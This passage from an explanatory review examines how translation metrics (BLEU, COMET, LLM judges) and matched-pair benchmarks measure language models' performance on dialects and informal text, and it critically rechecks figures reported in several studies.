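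Spelling differences can also reduce a short message's score to 0. Suppose the reference for the Cairo customer's message is *3ayez a3raf talabi feen delwa2ty*, and a system writes *fein dilwa2ti* for the last two words. The output matches 3 of 5 single words, 2 of 4 two-word sequences, 1 of 3 three-word sequences and 0 of 2 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these fractions, so the score is 0. The standard software, sacreBLEU, avoids this by default by treating the 0 of 2 as half a match, which gives a precision of 0.25 and a BLEU score of 39.8. A message with nothing wrong in it therefore scores either 0 or about 40, depending on a software setting. Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before applying the formula, so zeros are rare in published results, but the spelling mismatches still lower the score.

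### Learned metrics

In principle, a metric that compares meanings should avoid these errors. COMET, the most common one, starts from a language model trained on text in many languages. The model turns the source sentence, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content. COMET's developers train it to predict the scores that human raters gave to earlier machine translations. Some versions, such as COMET-Kiwi, compare the output only with the source and need no reference.

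Aepli and colleagues had several reasons to expect COMET to handle Swiss German poorly. Its underlying model had not been trained on Swiss German. Developers often train such metrics on ratings of Standard German translations, which could bias them towards standard spelling because the two varieties share many words. Earlier research had also found that learned metrics still depend heavily on overlap with the reference.

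To test the metrics, Aepli and colleagues had 1,997 English news sentences translated into the dialects of Bern and Zurich. They ran the same sentences through ten translation systems for each dialect, and native speakers rated the results without seeing the reference. COMET-22, a learned metric, was a reasonable guide to which system was better overall. Its average scores for whole systems had a correlation of about 0.90 with the ratings in both dialects, compared with 0.73 for Bern and 0.59 for Zurich with BLEU. Every metric was a poor guide to whether a particular sentence was right. On Kendall's measure of rank agreement, where 1 is perfect, COMET-22 got about 0.2, BLEU about 0.15 and chrF only 0.08, so chrF's tolerance of spelling differences did not make it better at recognising good sentences.

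The researchers also built a test from triples like the one above. A metric passes if it scores the version with the wrong meaning lowest, and the gap between the two correct versions is smaller than the gap between the wrong version and the next lowest. BLEU passed 14% of the Bern triples and 19% of the Zurich ones, while COMET-22 passed 24% and 31%. Aepli and colleagues compare these rates with a random rate of 50%, which seems too high. With three random scores, the wrong version comes last one time in three, and the gap above it is the larger one in half of those cases, so chance is about one in six. By that standard, BLEU did about as well as chance and COMET-22 did somewhat better, though it still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

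Further training on about 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web raised the pass rate of the team's own version of COMET from 22% to 32% for Bern and from 23% to 35% for Zurich. This suggests that part of the problem is too little dialect in the training data. Adding random typos to the training data also helped, but less.

Sun and colleagues, at Google, studied varieties with settled spelling: Brazilian and European Portuguese, mainland and Taiwanese Mandarin, and Indian and US English. They measured how often a metric scored a correct sentence in the other variety above one with a changed meaning, so chance is 50%. BLEU did so 35% of the time for both Portuguese and Mandarin, and BLEURT, a learned metric, 59% for both. The team then added a stage that trained the metric to identify which region a sentence came from. This raised a medium-sized metric's Portuguese result from 57% to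 65%, but didn't help the largest metric, which had already reached 82% without it. Using a larger underlying model apparently improved robustness more than the extra training did.

### References that disagree about informality

With informal text, what counts as a correct translation also depends on the instructions the test's makers gave their translators. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares these instructions for four sets of translated social media and forum posts. All four sets correct ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes, but they differ in many other ways. For example, PFSMB translates the French *ouiii* as "yesss", while RoCS-MT removes the extra letters. The paper looks at twelve features, such as abbreviations, capitals and hashtags, and these two sets treat only five of them in the same way.

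A system that writes "yesss" does well on PFSMB, whose references keep informal spelling, and loses points on RoCS-MT, whose references standardise it. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-9B the PFSMB instructions and scored it against RoCS-MT references, its BLEU and COMET scores fell. RoCS-MT's own instructions barely changed its scores against those references, which suggests that the model standardises informal text by default. A company that wants a chatty tone could easily reject the better system if it relied on scores against standardised references.

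COMET-Kiwi, which uses no reference, was less sensitive to the choice of style, but outputs written under the PFSMB instructions still got its lowest scores on three of the four sets. The low scores may be partly deserved, because when asked to keep the slang, Gemma sometimes produced bad English, such as "my life is sad rn now", where "rn" already means "right now". If any style will do, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend several references with different degrees of formality, or a metric without a reference. If a particular style matters, they recommend a language model as judge, with the same instructions as the translators.

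The problem also affects specialist documents. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) describes one in which "pitch" occurs 14 times and has two correct French translations, depending on the context. A metric that checks for consistent terminology severely penalizes the translation for using both.

### Output in the wrong variety

Scoring against a reference can also overrate a system that doesn't produce the dialect being tested. A standard sentence and its dialect version usually share many words, so a system that copies the standard sentence gets credit for every shared word. This is why an unchanged copy of the Najdi text in FLORES would score so highly as standard Arabic.

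Park, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech*, measured the effect in the opposite direction. They had five language models translate 900 standard Korean sentences into the dialects of Jeolla, Gyeongsang and Jeju. They checked the translations with a dialect classifier they had trained, which was about 95% accurate on held-out sentences.

| Model | BLEU | Outputs classified as the requested dialect |
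|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 58.5 | 3% |
| HyperCLOVAX | 47.6 | 3% |
| EEVE | 41.7 | 2% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 23.1 | 93% |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 11.4 | 1% |

Llama has the highest BLEU score of the five models for dialect translation, although it almost never wrote in the dialect. These models are older, but the problem is in the scoring, so it would affect newer models too.

Park and colleagues call Gemini the most successful model, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they did not test whether the translations kept the meaning. Real mistakes may therefore account for some of Gemini's low BLEU score. When the researchers put ten example translations into the prompt, Gemini's BLEU score rose to 49.1, and the classifier still assigned 85% of its outputs to the right dialect. A model can evidently write dialect and also match the reference fairly well, so writing dialect doesn't by itself explain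 a low score.

They also propose a dialect fidelity score, which measures whether an output is closer to the dialect reference or to the standard source:

DFS = log [(1 + cos(output, reference)) / (1 + cos(output, source))]

A model trained to tell the dialects apart turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Here "cos" is the cosine similarity between two sentences' lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A positive score means the output is closer to the dialect reference.

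In Park and colleagues' main example, the target is the Jeju dialect. A near-copy of the standard sentence gets a BLEU score of 52.5 and a score of −0.67 on their new fidelity measure. An output with several dialect endings gets 27.8 on BLEU and +0.67 on fidelity, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that these endings don't belong to the Jeju dialect. The fidelity score distinguishes the output from standard Korean, but here it doesn't show that the dialect is wrong. The measure is more useful alongside BLEU than as a replacement for it, and Park and colleagues also recommend using both.

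### Copying only the names

Scoring by overlap with a reference might also reward a system for copying the names of people and places from the source, since these often stay the same in translation. *Languages Still Left Behind* tests this on FLORES+ by using GPT-4o to pick the names out of each English sentence and treating the list of names as the translation. The researchers added the word "dummy" 50 times to each list to avoid BLEU's brevity penalty. Across the languages written in Latin letters, these fake translations averaged a BLEU score of 0.29, which the paper calls "non-trivial".

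The paper doesn't state the scale next to this figure, but it must be 0 to 100, as it is for the paper's other BLEU scores, such as 13.95 for a real translation system. If a sentence had 50 filler words and ten names that all matched the reference, the precision for single words would be 10 of 60, or 17%. Even if the names stood next to one another in the same order, the BLEU score would be about 15 out of 100, so an average of 29 out of 100 is impossible.

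The test shows that BLEU gives some credit for copied names, but a score of 0.29 out of 100 is close to zero, so it doesn't show that a system could do well on FLORES+ by copying them. Names may help more in a real but poor translation, where they can form longer matches with other correct words. The experiment doesn't measure that, because the copied names are surrounded only by filler.

### Language models as judges

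Asking native speakers would avoid many of these problems, but they can be hard to find. *LQM* (2026), in which people marked errors in Arabic dialect translations, left out translation into Jordanian and Yemeni Arabic because too few qualified speakers were available. It also notes that the lack of a standard spelling makes it harder to mark the location of errors consistently. Many researchers therefore use an **LLM judge**, a language model that grades another model's output. They can instruct it to ignore spelling, which they can't do with BLEU.

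*Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with older metrics such as BLEU. Written Bengali dialects vary in spacing as well as spelling. The phrase for "does not feel good" can be three words, *bhala lage na*, or one, *bhalalagena*, and BLEU finds no match between the two. The team had the model Gemma-3-27B translate standard Bengali into five dialects. Without seeing the automatic scores, native speakers then scored 125 of the translations from 0 to 10 for how closely they matched a human reference. Two language models scored the same translations, with instructions to accept any spelling that sounds the same.

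| Scoring method | Pearson correlation with people | Spearman correlation with people | Concordance with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B as judge | 0.524 | 0.595 | 0.506 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.395 |
| chrF | 0.470 | 0.485 | 0.186 |
| BLEU | 0.401 | 0.438 | 0.065 |

Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two methods rank the translations. Pearson correlation measures how closely their scores follow a straight line. Concordance also measures how close the scores are to being equal, so a metric that always gave half the human score would have a perfect Pearson correlation but low concordance.

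Sami and colleagues' main measure is concordance, and both judges score far higher on it than the traditional metrics. This favours the judges, because they used the same 0-to-10 scale as the people, while chrF wasn't designed for that scale. chrF did as well as GPT-OSS at picking out the better translations. Gemma's lead over chrF is more convincing in the ranking than in the Pearson correlation, where the difference could easily be chance with only 125 translations. The study supports using a good judge over BLEU, but it hardly supports the researchers' description of a "catastrophic failure" of traditional metrics.

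Gemma was also grading its own translations, which might have inflated the scores. Sami and colleagues answer that its scores were the closest to those of people who didn't know which model had produced the text. This is somewhat reassuring, but its concordance ranged from 0.73 for Mymensingh to 0.19 for Noakhali, with 25 translations per dialect.

The judges didn't always follow the instruction about spelling. In one Noakhali sentence, the translation and the reference used different spellings of the word for "one" that sound the same. A native speaker gave the translation 10, Gemma gave it 7 and GPT-OSS gave it 6. The instructions capped the score for a sentence with one wrong word at 7, so Gemma probably counted the spelling as an error. A judge can thus penalize a spelling difference as BLEU does, though less heavily.

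*Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) reports that Gemini 2's judgments of fluency in the northern Thai dialect Lanna had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with those of native speakers. This is between the correlations for the two Bengali judges, but the Thai team, unlike the Bengali team, considered it too low and relied on people instead. A correlation of about 0.5 may be acceptable for comparing averages over thousands of sentences, but it is too low for deciding whether an individual reply is fluent.

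Researchers often use a language model to rate output without checking whether its ratings are reliable. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), on translation into the Hutsul dialect of Ukrainian, uses such ratings as its main measure because the team had no opportunity for human evaluation. The team's distrust of BLEU is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model's ratings are reliable.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed the use of LLM judges in computational linguistics. A keyword search found 650 papers, of which only 33 used a judge in a multilingual or low-resource setting. The survey found that these papers tended to rely too heavily on the judge and often used only one. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an earlier test of five judges in 25 languages. Their average agreement was a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3,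 and it was lower for languages with little data. Even judges built for multilingual use had this weakness.

There is less evidence on code-switched text, where comparing against a reference is especially unreliable. A Cairo customer cancelling an order could write *3ayez a3mel cancel lel order* or *3ayez alghi el order*, which uses an Arabic verb instead of the English one. Both are correct, but they share only two words. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) cites earlier studies in which many existing metrics correlated weakly with human ratings of such text.

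*CodeMixBench* (2025), a set of code-switched tests, reports the most favourable figure for judges. A GPT model rated the test sentences, and a manual check of 20 per language pair found an average agreement of 91.4%. Agreement here is 1 minus the average percentage difference between the ratings, so a judge that gives 4 where a person gives 5 is in 80% agreement. If most sentences deserve similar ratings, even a judge that can't tell good ones from bad ones will score well. The figure is therefore not comparable with the correlations from Bengali and Thai, and it is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a natural switch between languages.

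### Nineteen models in nine Bengali dialects

Sami and colleagues then used a judge model to test how well models understand dialect questions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 400 questions in standard Bengali, such as what a term means or what an object is for. They translated these into nine dialects, and native speakers corrected every translation. Nineteen openly available models answered all versions in standard Bengali. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each model's answer to a dialect question with its answer to the standard version. It gave a score out of 10 based on comprehension, accuracy, completeness, clarity and length, with the most weight on comprehension. People rechecked the cases that Gemini marked as low-confidence.

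This is easier for a judge than rating dialect writing, because the answers are in standard Bengali and the judge also sees the standard version of each question. The correlations in the table above don't apply directly here, since they come from different judges and a different task. Gemini's scores agreed closely with GPT-OSS-20B's (concordance 0.86), but both models could still be wrong.

The 19 models averaged 7.68 on Tangail, a dialect close to standard Bengali, and 5.44 on Chittagong, which is much further from it. Their averages on the other seven dialects fell between 6.66 and 7.62. All 19 scored lower on Chittagong than on Tangail. Definition questions had the lowest average, 5.68, perhaps because misunderstanding a single word is enough to spoil the answer.

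Gemma-3-27B had the highest average, 8.71, and Mistral-7B the lowest, 2.26. Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, but Qwen3-235B scored below Qwen3-32B, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 8.20 against 8.70 for the 20B version. Much of the GPT-OSS difference is due to Chittagong, where the 120B version scored 5.12 and the 20B version 8.32.

These scores measure how much worse a model's answers become when the question is in dialect, not how good the answers are. A larger model may answer the standard question better, which leaves more room for its answers to get worse. Sami and colleagues point out that a model that answers both versions equally badly shows no loss. Anyone choosing a model for users in Chittagong would also need to know how many of its answers were correct.

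## Dialects: what changes when the meaning stays the same

The Bengali study did not count correct answers. To do that, researchers take a question with a known answer from an existing test, such as a maths problem, and rewrite it in a dialect without changing the numbers, the facts or the answer. The two versions form a **matched pair**. If a model solves the standard version but fails the dialect one, the difficulty of the maths can't be the reason.

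### Two measures of the gap

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 matched pairs. It gets both versions right in 780 pairs, both wrong in 120, only the standard version right in 70, and only the dialect version right in 30. It therefore scores 85% on the standard versions and 81% on the dialect versions. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the 100 pairs with different outcomes. McNemar's test, a common statistical test, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 if dialect made no difference. Because the test ignores the other 900 pairs, matched pairs can reveal much smaller gaps than a comparison of two unrelated tests.

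Researchers express the gap either as a difference (the standard score minus the dialect score) or as a ratio (the dialect score divided by the standard score). These can rank models differently. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested models on reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which about 33 million people speak. Two of the models scored as follows:

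| Model | Standard | AAVE | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 points | 0.95 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 points | 0.93 |

Gemma has the smaller accuracy gap when measured as a difference, and Qwen has the smaller gap when measured as a ratio. In relative terms, Qwen's error rate rises by more than half, from 7.7% to 12.1%, while Gemma's rises by only about 12%. An AAVE speaker would still get far more correct answers from Qwen.

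Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, prefer the ratio of dialect score to standard score because the difference between them depends heavily on the model's standard score. This is a fair point, but a ratio only makes sense if a score of zero means no ability. In one of their tests, Llama-3.1-8B kept 73% of its standard score on dialect input when measured with BLEU, and 90% with the learned metric BLEURT. The translations were identical, so the choice of metric accounts for the whole disagreement. Publishing both raw scores is safest because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

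### The first broad surveys

*Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) compared 30 varieties of seven languages in machine translation and 33 varieties of seven languages in speech recognition. The translation systems were Google's, Meta's NLLB and the University of Helsinki's OpusMT. The speech systems included OpenAI's Whisper and models from Google and Meta.

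The best predictor of how well a system handled a dialect was the dialect's vocabulary overlap with the best-served variety of the language. The correlation was 0.69 for translation into English and 0.48 for translation from English. The number of speakers had no reliable effect, and measures of wealth had little. So a large, prosperous community can still get poor service if its dialect is far from the standard.

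*DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) combines existing datasets for 281 varieties in 40 groups of related languages, covering ten tasks from grammatical analysis to translation. Most of its results come from mBERT and XLM-R, small models that need separate training for each task, though it also tests Mistral 7B on two tasks. It reports the gap as a share of the standard score (1 minus the ratio). For models trained only on English examples to identify a text's topic, the gap averaged 12.5% and ranged from 60.6% for Kurdish varieties to slightly below zero for Norwegian ones.

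The relative gap can be very misleading when the baseline score is close to zero. On one task, finding names in text, the average gap after training on each group's main variety was −28.6%, which suggests that dialects did better than standard varieties. But the gap for one group, Sorbian, was −1,163%, meaning that at least one variety scored more than twelve times as high as the baseline. Without Sorbian, the average would be positive.

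Many of the datasets in DialectBench are not matched pairs, and they vary in quality, size and subject matter. Faisal and colleagues say that a perfectly fair comparison would need parallel text that doesn't yet exist. DialectBench is good evidence that dialect gaps are common across the world's languages, but it and the 2023 study are too old to show how large the gaps are in current models.

### Reasoning problems in African American English

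The most careful English test is ReDial, described in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen AAVE speakers rewrote 1,216 problems in the dialect, taken from seven existing tests of programming, maths, logic and planning. People with a computer science background handled the programming problems. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that they kept the essential information.

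The team tested 13 models in late 2024. On average, they solved 59.7% of the standard problems and 52.9% of the AAVE ones. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. These are the results for seven of them without any instruction to reason step by step (differences come from unrounded scores):

| Model | Standard | AAVE | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 points | 0.97 |
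| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 points | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 points | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 points | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 points | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.1% | 46.0% | 7.2 points | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 points | 0.98 |

GPT-4o's average drop of 11.6 points is misleading because about four-fifths of it comes from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78% to 31%. Its logic score barely fell. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its planning score fell only from 76% to 66%, so it could evidently understand most of the AAVE planning problems. Someone using GPT-4o for another purpose could have seen a larger gap or a much smaller one.

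Having the model rephrase the question in standard English before answering generally raised scores, but scores on African American Vernacular English (AAVE) questions still fell short of those on standard English questions. The longer output also cost more.

Something about the AAVE versions besides their unfamiliarity must have lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard problems until the text was at least as hard for models to predict as the AAVE versions, and these two models still did better on the misspelled text.

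Dialect may not explain all of this, though. The rewriters could add fillers to make a problem sound natural, and often did. A plain programming instruction about whether two numbers in a list are close together becomes a chatty explanation with "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?". Some of the printed examples also contain typos, such as "tehn" for "then". People may well put such questions to a chatbot this way, but because the AAVE versions are more conversational than the originals, ReDial measures the combined effect of dialect and register.

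### Six regions of Vietnam

The same design gives smaller gaps in Vietnamese, but large differences between regions. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six dialect regions rewrite each of 400 standard items. The items test emotion recognition, reading comprehension with free and multiple-choice answers, and judging whether one statement follows from another. The ten models were GPT-4o, three sizes of Qwen2.5, two versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and two models adapted to Southeast Asia, Vistral and SeaLLM.

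Averaged over all models and regions, scores fell by 2.8 points. Northern rewrites, which are closest to the written standard, gave slightly higher scores than the originals, while southern rewrites lowered scores by 1.8 points. The largest drops, 4.7 and 6.2 points, were for two groups of provinces in north-central Vietnam. A company with customers in Huế would want the regional figure, because a single figure for "Vietnamese dialects" would hide these differences.

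Scores fell most on free-answer reading comprehension, by 9.8 points in the worst region. In this task, the question was in dialect and the passage was in standard Vietnamese. The model had to match a regional word in the question to a different word in the passage, as it would when a customer asks in dialect about a company's written returns policy.

GPT-4o had both the highest standard score, 77.8%, and the smallest average loss, about 1 point. Vistral lost only about 1.5 points, but its standard score was just 51.3%. A narrow gap can mean very little. On the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, the smallest Qwen model scored exactly 33% in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects. That gives it a perfect ratio of 1, but guessing among the usual three answers would also score 33%.

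The smaller differences are less reliable for two reasons. Each task has only 100 items, so one answer moves a score by about a point. And reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost the original meaning and another 21.4% had kept only part of it. Tran and colleagues describe a step for resolving disagreements but don't report how many of these rewrites they repaired. If many remained, some answers marked wrong could be correct responses to a question that had changed. The researchers also chose items with many words that vary by region, which would make the gap larger than in a random sample of Vietnamese.

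### Japanese dialects in text and speech

A dialect speaker who talks to a voice assistant faces an extra difficulty, because pronunciation differs as well as wording. Mizumoto and colleagues compared text and speech using standard Japanese sentences that speakers of 20 dialects had put into their own dialect and recorded. Models translated either the transcript or the recording into English. The text models were Llama-3.1-8B and three models designed for Japanese (Swallow, LLM-jp and Sarashina). For the speech versions, the researchers connected each model to the part of Whisper that processes sound.

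The models kept 73% to 86% of their BLEU score on standard Japanese when given dialect text, and 64% to 78% when given dialect speech. Dialects that were hard in writing were usually hard in speech too, with a correlation of 0.85 on BLEU. Tsugaru and Akita, both from the far north of Japan's main island, were among the hardest. Training the speech models on recordings of other dialects generally helped, as did further training of the part that processes sound.

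The speech figures are less reliable than the text ones. No recordings of the standard sentences existed, so the researchers compared a synthetic voice reading them with real people speaking dialect, and part of the difference may come from the voice rather than the dialect. Mizumoto and colleagues give this difference in voices as the reason some individual speech ratios were well above 1. In addition, GPT-4o wrote the reference translations. A text test like this can probably show which dialects will cause trouble in a voice service, but not how much.

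### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

In the 2023 study, better translation systems had larger gaps because they had improved more on the standard than on the dialects, most clearly in Finnish. In the newer studies, better models have neither consistently larger nor consistently smaller gaps. In ReDial, Llama-3-8B lost less than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, mainly because it solved fewer than half the problems in any form. The highest-scoring model, o1, also had a small gap. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, which might help with unfamiliar wording. But instructing other models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It reduced GPT-4o's gap from 11.6 points to 4.3 and increased GPT-4's from 6.7 to 11.5.

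Yang repeated the ReDial experiment with newer models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, GPT-5.5 Mini from 90.1% to 86.7%, Llama 70B from 73.7% to 69.3% and Llama 8B from 55.9% to 50.2%. Qwen 8B, one of the two smallest open models tested, had the smallest drop, at 1.5 points. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because Yang turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, corrected errors in them and made the planning problems harder.

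Choosing a stronger model helps dialect speakers, but it doesn't serve them as well as speakers of standard English. GPT-5.5 solved more problems in AAVE than Llama 70B did in standard English, yet it still made about a third more mistakes in AAVE than in standard English.

### Dialect written by rules and by models

Paying speakers to rewrite thousands of items is slow, so many researchers generate dialect automatically. The most common tool, Multi-VALUE, applies rules for grammatical features that linguists have documented in each variety of English. A setting called feature density controls how many of the possible changes the tool makes. At the maximum of 1.0, the tool makes all of them.

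*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) used this maximum setting to test email assistants on three tasks. The assistant answered questions from an email archive in EnronQA, used software tools over several turns of conversation in ToolTalk, and carried out office tasks in WorkBench. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Terra. The first row gives its scores on the original requests, and the other rows give the change in points. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level, before correction for the number of comparisons.

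| Version of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

On ToolTalk, the assistant completed 38% of conversations in Indian English instead of 53%. This is a large drop, but ToolTalk has only 50 conversations. Most of the changes on WorkBench are small enough to be chance. The losses on EnronQA are more consistent and mostly arise after the search. Across the four varieties, the system found the right email only 0.9 percentage points less often, but answered correctly 3.0 points less often.

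Phrasing a request indirectly, as a hint or a stated need, lowered scores on ToolTalk by 22.4 points, more than dialect did. The assistants seem sensitive to wording in general, so a lower score on dialect requests here doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge of the dialect.

The dialect requests also probably don't resemble what anyone would write. People use the features of their dialect only some of the time, depending on the person and the situation, but the rules at this setting apply every feature wherever it fits. Chen and colleagues call the requests synthetic stress tests and make no claims about speakers. An LLM judge checked that each request still meant the same thing. The researchers manually checked 20 requests in each of six styles, such as indirect and verbose, but none of the dialect versions. The table therefore doesn't show that a company's Indian customers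 will complete a quarter fewer tasks.

In the one direct comparison with human writing, rule-generated dialect understated the gap, even with every feature switched on. Lin and colleagues applied Multi-VALUE's AAVE rules to the standard ReDial problems at increasing densities. Scores generally fell as the density rose, but even at 1.0 the drop was usually much smaller than with the human-written versions. Of the five models compared, only Phi-3-Mini did worse on the rule-generated text.

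The rules seem to miss much of what makes the human versions difficult. They change grammar, while the speakers also changed phrases and how the problem addresses the reader. This led to two problems the rules would not have produced. One AAVE version replaced the instruction to "encode" the answer in a certain format with one to "wrap" it up, and GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function" as a general remark rather than an instruction about what to call the function.

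This comparison doesn't show which gap is more accurate. The human versions include the fillers and typos, and people hired to write in dialect may use more of it than they would in an ordinary message. Rule-made text can thus exaggerate a dialect's grammar and still understate the difficulty for models. The direction of the error may also differ from one variety to another, and no one has made the same comparison for the four varieties in the email study.

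A language model can write the dialect instead. For *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences per variety and had it rewrite items from 12 tests in AAVE and in Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 rewrites, which averaged at least 6 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. Language models also preferred these rewrites to Multi-VALUE's, usually by a wide margin, but a model's preference for model-written text isn't strong evidence that speakers would agree.

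Gupta and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, and their published version covers seven models. They conclude that models do consistently worse on dialect, but their figures are much more mixed than that. These are some of DeepSeek-V3's results for AAVE:

| Test | Standard | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K), direct answer | 89.5% | 60.9% |
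| Maths problems (GSM8K), step by step | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC), direct answer | 81.7% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), direct answer | 90.0% | 91.9% |
| Programming (MBPP), step by step | 74.3% | 86.5% |

A 12-point improvement in programming from adding dialect is hard to believe, and the two columns may not cover the same items. The researchers removed every rewrite that was too similar to its original (a BLEU score of 0.7 or more out of 1), which left a different set of items for each dialect. Yet on HumanEval, another programming test, the standard score stays between 94.1% and 94.3% across all five dialects. That 0.2-point spread is smaller than the effect of a single question, which is worth at least 0.6 points because the test has at most 164 questions. The standard scores therefore probably don't come from exactly the filtered items. If so,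 the scores aren't matched pairs, and part of each gap depends on which questions survived the filter.

The filter also changes what the test measures, because it removes sentences that are close to standard English. AAVE speakers write many such sentences, and a fair sample would include them. Removing them is a sensible way to find a model's weaknesses, but the resulting gap applies only to the sentences that differ most from standard English.

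Of the three methods, human rewriting is the most likely to show what speakers would face, provided that other speakers check the result. Rule-made text helps researchers find which grammatical features cause errors, because they can introduce the features one at a time. Model-made text is cheap to produce and more varied, but errors in the rewriting can be mistaken for errors by the model being tested. All three methods start from an item in the standard variety, so they can't show how people would have asked the question if they had thought of it themselves, and neither can the Arabic texts that translators adapted from the standard.

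### Looking for the cause

Yang looks for the source of the gap at each stage of building and running a model and concludes that every stage contributes. Most of the measurements, however, show only that models process dialect differently, not that this difference causes wrong answers.

Yang first checked that the matched texts mean the same thing, using a model that represents texts as lists of numbers. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, rule-made dialect scored over 0.98 against the standard original, human-written AAVE tweets scored 0.92 against their standard versions, and unrelated texts scored 0.41. These scores rule out gross mistranslation but not small changes of meaning, such as an ambiguous quantity in a maths problem. Yang also ran the check on tweets and rule-made text rather than on the ReDial problems used to measure accuracy.

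The next stage is tokenisation, which splits text into tokens, the common words or pieces of words that language models process. A tokeniser may keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three. In the tweets, AAVE needed about seven more tokens per hundred words than standard English. Since companies usually charge by the token, AAVE speakers pay slightly more. But token counts explain wrong answers poorly. Rule-made Indian and Singapore English needed fewer tokens than standard English, yet these two varieties did worst in the email study's ToolTalk test.

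Yang tested the tokeniser's influence more directly by feeding nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models the ReDial problems one character at a time, so that both versions were split in the same way. If the splitting of words caused the gap, the gap should have closed. It widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant change overall. Yang writes in the introduction that the method narrowed the difference in the models' uncertainty in processing the two versions, but the detailed results show no consistent narrowing.

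This is the study's best evidence about cause, because Yang changed one thing and observed the effect. It shows that the way the tokeniser splits a question at test time is not the main problem. The tokeniser could still matter through training, since the models had learned from text split in the usual way, and a model trained on characters from the start might behave differently.

To study training, Yang calculated each text's gradient, the direction in which training on that text would change the model's parameters. On average, the AAVE and standard English versions of the same problem had a gradient similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English.

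Yang takes this to mean that dialect is harder for models to learn from. A simpler explanation is that gradients mostly reflect the form of a text. Standard English scored 0.34 against the original when given random capital letters, and 0.36 with 15% of its characters missing. Unrelated standard problems may also look alike because they share stock sentences that the AAVE speakers reworded, such as the one that introduces the rules in every planning problem. The result shows that training on standard text would not automatically teach a model the dialect version, but Yang didn't train any models, so it doesn't show that the dialect would be harder to learn.

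After the main training, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers, to teach a language model which answers people prefer. A reward model that gave dialect lower scores could pass that bias on to the language model. Yang gave ten reward models the same problem and correct answer in standard English and AAVE. They scored standard English slightly higher for programming and AAVE slightly higher for logic and planning. When they scored single tokens without context, they gave higher scores to those found only in dialect texts. The differences were small and changed with the task, so these reward models would be unlikely to correct a dialect gap, but the test gives no reason to think they create one.

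Finally, Yang compared dialect with other changes to the ReDial problems. AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while typos, odd capitalization and translation into other languages each lowered it by 1.2 points or less. Yet the models' internal representations of the AAVE problems were closer to those of the standard problems than the representations of the other altered versions were. As in ReDial's typo experiment, models lost more accuracy on dialect than its unfamiliar appearance would explain.

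Yang acknowledges that the study can't identify when the gap arises because it didn't train any models. Finding out would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of dialect text and comparing their gaps. The Japanese study did this on a small scale for speech, and more dialect in training helped.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

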